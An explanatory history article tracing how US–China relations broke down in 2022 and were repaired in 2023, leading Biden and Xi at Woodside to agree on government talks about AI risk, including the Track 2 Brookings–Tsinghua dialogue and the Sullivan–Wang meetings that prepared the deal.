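# The 2023 Woodside agreement to open US–China government talks on AI

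## How US–China relations broke down in 2022 and were repaired in 2023

On 15 November 2023 US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met at the Filoli estate in Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments would hold talks on artificial intelligence (AI). The White House, in its *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), said the talks would address "the risks of advanced AI systems" and improve AI safety. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), recorded the agreement more briefly, as one item in a list of areas for dialogue and cooperation.

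Both documents are readouts, which are a government's own published summaries of a diplomatic meeting and have not necessarily been approved by the other side. The leaders gave their commitment orally, so these two readouts are the closest thing to an official text of it. Both use the phrase "government talks", which means the presidents had promised what diplomats call Track 1 talks, held between officials. Track 1.5 talks mix officials with outside experts, and Track 2 talks involve only outside experts. Track 1 contact between the two countries had broken down twice in the previous fifteen months.

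### The channels Beijing cut in August 2022

Relations had been worsening since 2018, when the Trump administration put tariffs on $50 billion of Chinese goods, according to the Associated Press report *China's top diplomat visits Washington to help stabilize ties* (Tang and Lee, 2023). Disputes over human rights, the South China Sea, Taiwan, technology and Covid-19 then made them worse.

In early August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims as its own territory. The Chinese military began exercises in six zones just off the island's coasts, and Chinese officials told state media that missiles had flown over Taiwan, according to OPB's *China halts climate and military dialogue with US over Pelosi's Taiwan visit* (2022). On 5 August the foreign ministry in Beijing published eight countermeasures, which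 it set out in *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). It cancelled three military channels:

- the Theater Commanders Talk, which a translation by a US Air Force research body, the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *ITOW* (2022), renders more plainly as a phone call between the heads of the two militaries' regional commands;
- the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, an annual policy meeting at the level of a US deputy assistant secretary of defense;
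- meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, at which the US Indo-Pacific Command and Chinese naval and air forces discuss operational safety.

It also suspended five kinds of civilian cooperation:

- the repatriation of illegal immigrants;
- legal assistance in criminal matters;
- joint work against transnational crime;
- counternarcotics;
- talks on climate change.

The maritime safety meetings had run regularly since 1998, according to *US-China Relations* (Gupta, 2024), a review of the period by an analyst at the Institute for China-America Studies. They stopped while Chinese forces were firing missiles around Taiwan, when the two militaries most needed a routine way to discuss close encounters. The loss of counternarcotics cooperation also hurt Washington, because China was the main source of the precursor chemicals that traffickers use to make fentanyl, a synthetic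 opioid. In the White House's *Background Press Call on Administration Travel to China* (2024), a senior US official later said that the United States could not adequately tackle fentanyl without China.

The list leaves out trade and finance. Judging from the list alone, the Chinese government seems to have chosen channels that American officials valued and spared those that commerce between the two countries depended on.

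### Bali and the balloon

The first attempt at repair came three months later, when Biden and Xi met in Bali, Indonesia, on 14 November 2022, during the summit of the G20 group of large economies. It was their first in-person meeting since Biden took office, and it lasted more than three hours (Michigan Public, 2022). Michael Schuman, a fellow at a Washington think tank, wrote in the Atlantic Council's *What did Xi and Biden just accomplish?* that the meeting ended "an especially icy stretch" in which the United States had also announced new export controls on advanced technology.

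The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2022) records that Biden told Xi the United States would keep competing vigorously, that competition should not turn into conflict, and that both governments had to keep lines of communication open. This was the Biden administration's policy of managed competition, in which open communication was meant to prevent conflict.

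The practical results were modest. The leaders told their teams to work out principles for the relationship. They agreed to authorize senior officials to keep talking and encouraged joint working groups, in which officials from both governments meet repeatedly on a single subject. They also agreed that Secretary of State Antony Blinken would visit China. Both governments stressed the need to cooperate on climate, which BNN Bloomberg's *Biden and Xi finally met at the G-20 summit in Bali* took as a sign that the suspended climate talks would resume.

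The two governments' accounts of the Bali meeting differ. According to the Chinese readout of Woodside, Biden gave five assurances in Bali: the United States did not want a new Cold War, did not want conflict with China, would not try to change China's political system, was not directing its alliances against China and did not support independence for Taiwan. The White House's Bali readout contains no such list. On Taiwan, it stresses that the US one-China policy had not changed and says that Biden objected to Chinese pressure on the island. The meeting gave Chinese officials promises they could later hold Biden to and gave American officials a procedure for further talks.

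That procedure worked for a few weeks. Officials responsible for finance, trade, climate and defence held talks in person, Orange Wang reported in the South China Morning Post (*Joe Biden-Xi Jinping meeting at G20 sets stage for improved communications*). Blinken prepared for the first visit to China by a secretary of state in over four years, according to the radio station WYSU (2023). Then, in the first days of February 2023, a Chinese balloon appeared over Montana, which has about 150 silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles.

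Blinken postponed the trip on 3 February. He told Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, by phone that the balloon was a clear violation of US sovereignty and international law, and he said publicly that its arrival on the eve of his visit had damaged the talks he was ready to hold, as VOA reported. A State Department official gave reporters a more practical reason, saying the balloon would have "significantly narrowed the agenda" if Blinken had gone, according to Semafor's *Blinken cancels visit to China*.

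China gave a different account. In the *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks* (2023) of 4 February, it said the airship was civilian, was used mainly for meteorological research, and had little ability to steer. Westerly winds had carried it far off course, which the spokesperson called force majeure, an event beyond anyone's control. The spokesperson also left room for diplomacy to continue, citing the presidents' agreement in Bali to maintain contact at all levels and noting that neither government had ever formally announced a visit.

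The shooting down of the balloon left little room for diplomacy. On 4 February, a US F-22 fighter destroyed it with a missile off South Carolina. The Pentagon immediately requested a call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China declined, Ely Ratner, the assistant secretary of defense responsible for the region, told the Senate five days later in the *Statement by Ely S. Ratner* (2023). Chinese defence ministry spokesman Tan Kefei explained in a statement carried by The Washington Times (2023) that the use of force had "failed to create a proper atmosphere" for dialogue between the militaries. Xi also refused to take a call from Biden, according to Gupta.

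Accounts differ on how complete the break was. Axios' *Sullivan meets with China's top diplomat as U.S. seeks to reopen communication* (2023) described lines of communication, particularly on defence, as largely severed. In the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official* (2023), an unnamed US official spoke of "a bit of pause in engagement". That official was flying home from the first serious attempt to restart contact and had good reason to choose mild words. In November, when the summit was already certain, another official told reporters more frankly that the episode had shown how hard it was to reach anyone important in Beijing.

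### From Vienna to Washington

Relations began to recover through private talks. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security advisor, met Wang Yi, the head of the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office, in Vienna on 10 and 11 May 2023. Sullivan had met Wang's predecessor, Yang Jiechi, four times, most recently in Luxembourg almost eleven months earlier, but had not yet met Wang through this channel.

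The two men and their teams talked for more than eight hours over two days, though only about half of that was actual conversation because speakers had to stop while an interpreter repeated each passage. Neither government publicised the meeting in advance. The US official who briefed reporters afterwards said that it had come together fairly quickly and that meeting in a third country was often easier than meeting in either capital. The official also said both sides saw value in a "low-profile channel" for the hardest issues.

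The official also claimed that the Chinese statement on Vienna departed from earlier ones by recognising a need to stabilise the relationship and manage competition. The Woodside readouts partly support this. Both governments wrote that the leaders had stressed "responsibly managing competitive aspects of the relationship", and the identical wording suggests that officials had negotiated the sentence. But Xi had not accepted the American framing of the relationship as a competition. In the Chinese readout, he tells Biden that competition between major countries cannot solve the problems of either country or of the world.

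The other claim was that Washington had accepted no preconditions and did not regard dialogue as something to obtain through concessions. A reporter on the call cited a news report, published that day, that the State Department had held back sanctions and export controls on the Chinese telecoms company Huawei after the balloon incident. The official neither confirmed nor denied the report, and referred the question to the State Department.

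Sullivan and Wang laid the groundwork in Vienna for Blinken's postponed trip, according to the White House's 2024 account. They did not discuss dates, according to the briefing in May. Blinken went to Beijing in June and met Xi. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen, climate envoy John Kerry and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo followed over the summer.

These visits got the two governments talking again before they resumed cooperating. Gupta recounts that when Blinken asked for action against Chinese suppliers of fentanyl precursors, his hosts accused the United States of "forcing others to take medicine for one's own illness". Counternarcotics work remained suspended, and the military channels remained cancelled. Raimondo's department made more progress, setting up a working group on commercial issues with China's Ministry of Commerce in August.

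Sullivan and Wang, who by then was also foreign minister, met again in Malta on 16 and 17 September. The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2023) records a promise of further high-level contact and of consultations "in key areas". The Chinese version, Xinhua's *Senior Chinese official Wang Yi meets U.S. Sullivan* (2023), lists those areas as Asia-Pacific affairs, maritime affairs and foreign policy, and reports Wang's warning that Taiwan was the first red line in the relationship. The American text does not mention a summit, but the official who briefed reporters in August 2024 said the Malta meeting was partly meant to prepare for Woodside.

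Other signs pointed the same way. Xi had skipped the G20 summit in New Delhi on 9 and 10 September, where he could have met Biden. Gupta reads that month's contacts as evidence that both governments were aiming for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in San Francisco in November. Within about a month, Xi answered three letters from friendly Americans, including one from veterans of the Flying Tigers, the American volunteers who flew for China in the Second World War. On 9 October he met for 80 minutes with six US senators led by Majority Leader Charles Schumer, the first congressional delegation to visit China in four years.

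Chinese officials also travelled to the United States. Vice President Han Zheng met Blinken in New York on 18 September, during the United Nations General Assembly. Wang Yi arrived in Washington on 26 October for a three-day visit, the first to the city by a Chinese foreign minister since 2018. He spent nine hours with Blinken and Sullivan and an hour with Biden, according to a Reuters report in the Inquirer, *US, China agree to work toward an expected Biden-Xi summit*. Vice Premier He Lifeng met Yellen on 10 November.

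Wang's meeting with Sullivan on 27 October was their third of the year, and this time the White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2023) openly mentioned "working together towards" a meeting of the presidents in San Francisco. Neither this readout nor the one from Malta mentions AI. Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told Tang and Lee that Wang had probably come to settle the agenda and negotiate "potential deliverables", the concrete results that officials prepare in advance for leaders to announce at a summit. Kennedy was judging from outside the talks, but his account fits the timing, since the presidents were due to meet in less than three weeks.

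Lower-ranking officials met often in those weeks. The US Treasury and its Chinese counterparts held the first meetings of an Economic Working Group on 23 October and a Financial Working Group on 25 October. The two countries' envoys on North Korea spoke on 30 October, and their maritime affairs officials met on 3 November. Some low-level military contact also resumed. The Pentagon's country director for China attended the Xiangshan Forum, a security conference in Beijing, in late October.

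On 7 November Mallory Stewart, an assistant secretary of state, discussed nuclear arms control with Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, including a proposal that each country notify the other of missile launches. According to Gupta, the AI talks agreed eight days later were meant to keep unsupervised AI from directing critical weapons, above all in nuclear command and control, which means the people, procedures and systems through which leaders decide to use nuclear weapons and their forces carry out the decision. That aim does not appear in either government's readout of Woodside.

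By November, a request for government talks on a new subject was no longer unusual. The White House readout of the Woodside summit lists ten fields of working-level consultation, from finance and arms control to agriculture and disability. At the press conference afterward, Biden credited the groundwork laid by several months of high-level diplomacy (White House, *Remarks by President Biden in a Press Conference*, 2023).

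### Why both governments wanted calm by the autumn

American motives are better documented than Chinese ones because US officials repeatedly briefed reporters before the summit. The United States was dealing with the war in Ukraine and, since October, the war between Israel and Hamas. The Associated Press' *U.S. and China seek to ease tensions ahead of possible Biden-Xi summit* (2023) presented Washington's search for common ground with China against that background. US officials thought China had considerable leverage with Iran, the main backer of Hamas, and wanted Chinese leaders to use it. They were also disappointed by China's support for Russia.

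The presidential elections due in Taiwan in early 2024 and in the United States that November were a second reason to repair relations. On a White House press call on 9 November 2023, an official warned that they could make for "quite a bumpy year". Officials wanted the presidents to explain their positions on Taiwan to each other in private before the voting started, and to reopen military channels before an incident required them. The officials added that allies expected the two powers to keep their rivalry under control.

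There is much less evidence about the Chinese side. Wang Yi said on arriving in Washington that China wanted to return the relationship to "healthy, stable and sustainable development", a stock phrase that explains little. The Chinese readout of Woodside is more informative. It says Xi asked the United States to lift its unilateral sanctions, take Chinese concerns about export controls and investment screening seriously, stop arming Taiwan and support what he called peaceful reunification. None of these requests could advance while the leaders were not speaking, so Xi needed a calmer relationship to press them. That is an inference from his public demands, and it does not show that he expected Biden to grant any of them.

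Xi also had a stake in the visit going well. He had not been to the United States since 2017, and on the 9 November press call a PBS reporter said that Chinese diplomats were pressing their American counterparts on both the substance of the visit and its style, down to what Xi would see from his car. The US official replied that such negotiations were always intense and that nothing about these was especially new.

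American officials insisted that friendlier diplomacy had not changed their strategy, which they summarized as "invest, align, compete". "Invest" meant spending on American industry and infrastructure, including semiconductor factories. "Align" meant working more closely with allies, as in the AUKUS defence partnership with Australia and Britain and the Camp David summit with Japan and South Korea. "Compete" covered the measures Beijing objected to most, such as restrictions on technology and on American investment in China. Ratner used the phrase in Senate testimony the week after the balloon incident, and officials repeated it nine months later, days before the summit.

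Events supported their main point. On 17 October, nine days before Wang landed in Washington, the Commerce Department tightened its export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and Wang still came. The claim that Washington made no concessions to secure dialogue is less well supported. The day after Woodside, the Commerce Department removed a Chinese police forensic institute from its trade blacklist as part of a counternarcotics arrangement, although, as Gupta notes, the reasons for blacklisting it had not changed.

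The same officials were unsure what the Chinese government intended. Asked on 9 November whether both sides truly wanted stability, one said the larger question was how long it would last, that is, whether China was taking these steps for "tactical or short-term measures" or wanted a real improvement in relations. The administration planned to test its assumptions about China's intentions closely. Xi had his own complaint about reliability, and in the Chinese readout he asks both countries to refrain from "flip-flopping" and respect each other's red lines.

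With that doubt unresolved, the officials told reporters not to expect a long list of deliverables. When a Reuters journalist asked whether fentanyl, artificial intelligence and detained Americans would come up, they said all three might.

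## How AI risk became a subject for diplomacy before the summit

By November 2023, experts from the United States and China had been discussing artificial intelligence for four years, mostly outside government, while official attempts to discuss it had gone badly. The experts' discussions were part of the reason American officials could name AI as a possible summit topic that month.

### The Pentagon's rejected requests

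Gregory Allen was director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In a 2022 CSIS commentary, *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, he wrote that during his time there the Defense Department twice asked the Chinese military to discuss reducing the risks of military AI. The Chinese military refused both times to put the subject on the agenda. The requests were unclassified, but the US government had never acknowledged them.

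Allen was worried about accidents. An AI-based early-warning system in China might wrongly report an American surprise attack, for example, and Chinese forces might then start a war believing they were retaliating. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US advisory body, had recommended talks with the Chinese military about such dangers.

Some prominent Chinese figures publicly called for the same thing. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), wrote in the New York Times in 2020 that the two militaries would need more rules on AI. Allen thought Chinese officials had little incentive to go further, since calling for talks earned them a good reputation and the Pentagon already published much about its own safeguards.

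He also pointed out that China's foreign ministry cannot speak with authority for the PLA, which belongs to the Communist Party and not to the government. The Woodside promise of "government talks" therefore does not obviously commit the Chinese military to anything, although Xi heads both the state and the party's military commission.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gave a similar account in Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks* (2023), published just before the summit. He had heard that the United States had approached China "at different points" about military AI and had "gotten burned", or at least that US diplomats felt the Chinese side was not engaging seriously. Allen, by contrast, was writing about his own department, though both may have had the same episodes in mind. Neither says when the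 approaches took place or gives a Chinese account of them.

If the two men are right, American officials had good reason to expect another refusal, and they probably wanted some sign of Chinese interest before involving the president. That is an inference, and neither account explains what persuaded Washington to try again.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

An unofficial channel opened in 2019. That July, the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing held a session on AI at its World Peace Forum. Afterwards, staff of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, asked Fu Ying, the center's chair and a former vice foreign minister, about starting a dialogue on AI and national security. Xiao Qian, the center's deputy director, described this in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), a public discussion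 among participants.

The first round took place in Beijing in October 2019, the second in Munich in February 2020 and the third by video that October, according to *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020). Fu wrote it with John Allen, a retired four-star Marine general who was then president of Brookings. Two private organisations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, paid for the meetings.

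Many participants had government experience. Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense in the Biden administration, led the American delegation in later rounds. The Chinese team included two retired PLA senior colonels, a specialist in military law and "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified", according to Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024).

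Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, said the organisers feared a military AI arms race between the two countries. They also worried that if each side believed the other did not understand how AI systems fail, both would be tempted to skip precautions and deploy quickly. In the early rounds the two teams therefore exchanged memos on how AI fails. Meserole considered these among the most useful documents of the project, because they made it harder to argue that the other side was ignorant of the dangers.

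The first three rounds dealt with four questions:

- whether some targets or places should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons;
- how human oversight and proportionate use of force could prevent unintended escalation;
- whether countries should limit the data used to train such weapons, or agree not to corrupt each other's data;
- what part the two countries should play in setting international norms.

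The Chinese team proposed grading weapons on a five-step scale, from semi-automated to fully automated, so that the two sides could specify what role humans should have at each level. Both teams agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law and operate under appropriate human oversight. They kept the talks confidential until December 2020, when Fu publicly called for official discussions and John Allen called for sustained diplomatic dialogue.

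Later rounds used scenarios and war games. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote scenarios about accidents that could have been either country's fault and did not say which country was which. When the teams met in person, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same side. Each team also wrote scenarios for the other, and Schneider found that the scenarios a team chose showed what it feared most.

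The teams found that they lacked shared definitions of basic terms. At the seventh round they set up a terminology group, which held its first meeting by video on 10 August 2023, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Holds the First Meeting of the Terminology Working Group* (2023). A year later the two sides published separate glossaries. In the American version, Brookings (2024) defines "meaningful human control" as requiring informed, conscious decisions by operators, enough information to judge whether an action is lawful, and properly tested weapons with trained users. Dong Ting, a member of the Chinese team, said the group had used this term to examine how each country's security culture shaped its view of risk, not just to agree on a definition. Work on the glossaries began three months before the Woodside summit, but they came too late to influence it.

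DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) quotes a participant in the Thailand meeting who said that without Track 2 talks, AI "probably wouldn't have been" among the seven deliverables of the Woodside summit. The participant said the subject was so complicated that officials needed to become comfortable with it before recommending it to their leaders. Former officials helped by describing the talks to old colleagues "over a beer", and hoped that their Chinese counterparts were doing the same.

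The claim is plausible, but it is weak evidence. The speaker was anonymous and had an interest in the success of Track 2, and DefenseScoop quotes no serving official who confirms the story. The article also does not name the organisers of the Thailand meeting, so the claim may not refer to the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. The same article shows how far apart participants could be. An American recalled that, during one discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese official, who may have been joking, proposed a "75% safety level" and, when the Americans objected, asked whether the cost was one dead American.

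There is better evidence that the Chinese government knew about the unofficial talks and was happy to be associated with them. When Semafor asked the Chinese embassy in Washington about AI before the summit, its spokesman, Liu Pengyu, pointed to discussions between "think tanks and experts" from the two countries. Brookings wrote in *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* that the teams had worked discreetly, in part to help the governments gain confidence in dealing with each other directly. That account appeared after Woodside, when it was easy to present the dialogue as preparation for official talks.

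R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the dialogue, made the more modest claim in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that Track 2 lets experts explore possible areas of agreement while governments keep "total deniability" about the results. That deniability also makes it hard to trace an idea from a Track 2 meeting to a president's briefing papers. The dialogue did survive the collapse of official contact in 2022, and it had reached its fourteenth round by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

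### The Hague, February 2023

The first international summit on military AI opened in The Hague on 15 February 2023, eleven days after the United States shot down the Chinese balloon. The Netherlands organised it, with South Korea as co-host, and reported some 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities and civil society (Government of the Netherlands, 2023).

The REAIM summit ended with a "call to action" in which governments promised to develop and use military AI in line with their international legal obligations and without undermining international security. Both the United States and China signed, as Reuters reported in the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*. Reuters counted more than 60 signatories, while Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*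 counts 57 states. The text was not legally binding, and critics complained that it did not address AI-guided drones or the danger that AI could escalate a conflict.

On the second day, the United States published its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It went further on nuclear weapons, calling for states to keep "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*. Biden and Xi affirmed a narrower version of this principle in Lima in November 2024.

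China did not endorse the American declaration. Its representative in The Hague, Tan Jian, said countries should work through the United Nations and oppose attempts to gain military dominance through AI. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2023) presented his message as a call for unity. Thirty-two states had joined the declaration by 1 November, when Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first endorsements, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023).

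At The Hague, Beijing signed a general statement on military AI even in the middle of a diplomatic crisis with Washington. Gregory Allen's colleagues had wanted China to discuss the subject with the Pentagon, but it had not agreed to do so. Signing a broad, non-binding text alongside dozens of other countries committed China to little, so the signature is almost no evidence of whether Xi would accept bilateral talks nine months later.

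### From military AI to advanced models

Until late 2022, experts and officials from the United States and China had mostly discussed weapons in their talks about AI. That began to change after the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Later that month, an open letter signed by Elon Musk and others called for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Scientists from both countries also signed it, including Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

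Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* explains that earlier systems did a narrow range of tasks, whereas some of the new ones could handle such varied requests that nobody could list all their uses in advance. A government worried about the new models therefore had to consider civilian companies and their products as well as its rival's armed forces. The White House readout's phrase "advanced AI systems" is similarly broad.

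According to the official summary of its meeting on 28 April 2023, the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's main decision-making body, called for attention both to developing artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-like abilities) and to preventing risks. On 30 May Xi chaired a meeting of the party's National Security Commission, which called for better security governance of data and AI, according to the published summary.

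These were early high-level statements about AI risk after ChatGPT's release, but the Chinese government's interest in the subject was older. Its 2017 plan for AI development aimed to avoid risks to social, economic and political stability, and in November 2020 Xi proposed a G20 meeting on AI. The 2023 statements made it safer for Chinese officials and scholars to discuss AI as a security problem. But neither summary explained which risks the leaders had in mind. They may have been thinking at least as much about online content and social stability as about losing control of powerful models.

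On 18 July the UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI, chaired by Britain. Zeng Yi and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, briefed the members. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, warned against losing control of the technology and argued for a central UN role in governing it. The US and Chinese governments could both speak there about AI as a threat to international security without having to negotiate with each other. The meeting produced no decision, and China's preference for the UN could just as well have been a reason to avoid bilateral talks.

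### Kissinger's visit and essay

Two days later, on 20 July, Xi received Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, in Beijing. Kissinger, then 100, had helped open relations between the two countries in the 1970s and had recently co-written a book about AI. Readers might credit him with the Woodside agreement because of his age, his standing in Beijing and his new interest in AI.

The evidence that AI came up in Kissinger's meeting is thin. Sun (2023), in *Kissinger's Recent Visit to China*, described a conversation about the importance of US–China relations and did not mention AI. Sun Chenghao is a fellow at Tsinghua's CISS and is listed as a member of the Chinese team in its 2024 dialogue with Brookings on AI, so he had reason to notice if the subject had come up. But his article was a commentary published two days after the meeting, not a transcript. Sun himself suggested that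 the two governments hold a dialogue on technology, mainly to manage their dispute over American restrictions.

Kissinger made his own views public on 13 October in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, a Foreign Affairs essay he wrote with Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist who writes about the risk of war between the United States and China. Kissinger and Allison (2023) urged Biden and Xi to discuss AI privately and in person around the time of the APEC meeting in San Francisco in November.

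Kissinger and Allison based their argument on nuclear history. The United States and the Soviet Union had competed for superiority but still found common interests, such as keeping nuclear weapons away from terrorists and additional states. Kissinger and Allison rejected proposals to pause AI development, abolish AI or hand control of it to a world body, because each would require great powers to give up some sovereignty. They wrote that no great power had ever given up a technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival.

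The two men also saw limits to the nuclear comparison. Private companies were developing AI, whereas governments had led the development of nuclear technology. Inspectors could count missiles but would struggle to observe work on software. AI was also advancing too fast for negotiations that lasted decades. They judged that the United States and China had a short period in which to agree on guidelines, since only those two countries could then train the most sophisticated models.

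Kissinger and Allison wanted each president to explain how he assessed the risks of AI, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it stopped its companies from exporting risks. A group of American and Chinese scientists and experts, modelled on Track 2 (unofficial) dialogues, would then advise the presidents. Formal negotiations between governments would come later.

The presidents discussed AI a month after the essay appeared, but the essay may not have been the reason. Kissinger and Allison mentioned only discussions with technology leaders and with "key scientists in both governments", and did not write that Kissinger had raised the subject with either president. Preparations for the summit had begun by the Malta meeting in September, so officials may already have been considering AI before the essay was published. The outcome also differed from the essay's proposal,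 which was for an unofficial advisory group and a conversation between leaders. Biden and Xi promised talks between their governments.

The essay may still have helped politically. A Republican elder statesman whom Xi called an old friend had publicly endorsed talks, which could have given both presidents some protection from critics at home. This is an inference, and nothing in the essay or in Sun's account shows that either president relied on it.

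### Beijing, Washington and Bletchley Park

In the month before Woodside, each government published a major policy on AI. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October, at a forum in Beijing for countries in China's Belt and Road investment programme. The initiative called for testing AI systems according to their level of risk, keeping them under human control and discussing an international governance body at the UN. It also opposed exclusive groups and technological barriers that hold back other countries' AI development. The United States had tightened its export controls on advanced chips the day before Xi's announcement.

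China's initiative gave its diplomats an approved position on AI safety to bring to a meeting with the Americans. The initiative did not propose talks with Washington, and its complaint about barriers suggested that such talks could easily turn into an argument about chips.

Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October. Among other things, it required companies to tell the government when they were training the most powerful models and to share the results of their safety tests. The reporting rule initially covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was more than any developer was known to have used at the time. American officials could now tell their Chinese counterparts what the United States was doing about such systems at home. However, the order's international provisions focused on allies and partners and did not call for a dialogue with China.

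Two days later the British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, north of London. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology. China-US Focus notes that both China and the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised the potential benefits and dangers of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The White House later named this kind of AI in its Woodside readout.

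Some American observers took China's attendance as a sign that it wanted to cooperate. Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, told Semafor in early November that Beijing seemed to be looking for ways to work with the United States and other countries on AI. Bletchley Park probably made an agreement at Woodside look more achievable, since neither government had to defend the idea of discussing AI safety with the other. It does not explain how the subject first reached the Woodside agenda, because Wang Yi's pre-summit visit to Washington had ended before delegates arrived in England.

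## The officials who prepared the AI agreement

American officials had raised AI with Wang Yi by mid-September 2023, about six weeks before the Bletchley Park summit and two months before the presidents met. After Jake Sullivan's two days of talks with Wang in Malta, a senior Biden administration official told reporters that Washington had offered to work with China on counternarcotics, AI and climate change, according to a Reuters report in BusinessLIVE (2023).

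Sullivan has since described, under his own name, how a proposal for AI talks reached the two leaders. Neither his accounts nor the most detailed press reconstruction of his meetings with Wang identifies who thought of it first.

### AI in the Vienna, Malta and Washington meetings

Sullivan and Wang may not have discussed AI when they first met, in Vienna in May. The White House summary of that meeting lists the bilateral relationship, global and regional security, the war in Ukraine and Taiwan, "among other topics". Sevastopulo (2024) reconstructed the meetings from interviews with American and Chinese officials in *The inside story of the secret backchannel between the US and China*, written for the Financial Times, and his account of Vienna does not mention AI either.

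But that summary is weak evidence, because the White House also left AI out of its statement on the Malta meeting, even though an official told reporters that the subject had come up. Axios' *Top Biden adviser meets with Chinese foreign minister* (2023) quotes the statement.

The Associated Press story *Biden's national security adviser holds two days of talks in Malta* also reported that the two men had discussed AI, along with counternarcotics and Americans detained in China. Reporters from both agencies probably heard the same briefing, so both stories may come from one unnamed official. Neither story includes Wang's response.

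Sevastopulo's account, published almost a year later, is more specific. He writes that in Malta, Sullivan and Wang discussed an AI dialogue as one of several possible outcomes of a summit. They also discussed reopening the military channels and a trade in which the United States would lift sanctions on a Chinese forensic institute if China cracked down on exports of fentanyl ingredients. One US official told him that the Malta talks were about "nailing down" what the summit would try to accomplish. Sevastopulo does not say which side proposed the AI dialogue.

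The outcome of the summit supports this account. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023) reported that Biden announced agreement afterwards on the same three subjects: military communications, counternarcotics and AI. Sevastopulo's sources already knew the result when they spoke and could have adjusted their story to fit it, but the Reuters report from September 2023, before the summit, also has AI and counternarcotics on the American list. It adds that there were "small or limited indications" that China might reopen some military contacts.

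The American side probably proposed AI as a subject. Each side brought its own strategic issues to these meetings, and a Chinese official told Sevastopulo that Wang had used the sessions in Vienna, Malta and later Bangkok to press three messages, none of them about AI risk: Taiwan was a red line, China rejected the American description of the relationship as a competition, and it opposed US export controls. This inference relies on one anonymous official's summary, which may have left out lesser subjects.

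Wang and Sullivan settled the last details of the summit in late October at Blair House, the government guest house across from the White House. Sevastopulo does not report what they said about AI there, but if the proposal was still under discussion after Malta, Blair House was the obvious place to finalize it.

### Sullivan, Wang and their staffs

In PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China* (2026), Sullivan said that he had held a series of high-level meetings with his Chinese counterpart and that "together we teed up for our two presidents" a proposal that they order talks on AI risk and safety. He did not say which meeting he meant or name the counterpart, who was almost certainly Wang. Sullivan met Wang three times in the six months before Woodside.

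This is a first-hand account from a named participant, which makes it better evidence than the anonymous briefings. But Sullivan was speaking more than two years after the summit, and he was urging Donald Trump and Xi to reach a similar agreement, which gave him a reason to present the first one as a joint success. He also placed the Geneva meeting in the summer of 2024, although it took place on 14 May.

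In the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Sullivan said he believed that Xi and Wang accepted "at a conceptual level" that the technology required some cooperation, and that they "authorized it", though with much less urgency than the Americans. Officials usually authorize what others propose, so his wording suggests that the proposal was American. This is weak evidence, since it rests on one word in an interview and Sullivan was describing other people's convictions.

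As a member of the Politburo, Wang had the rank to take such a proposal to Xi. American officials also found him easier to deal with than his predecessor, Yang Jiechi. One official told Sevastopulo that Wang argued forcefully but cared more about helping Sullivan understand China's position than about scoring points.

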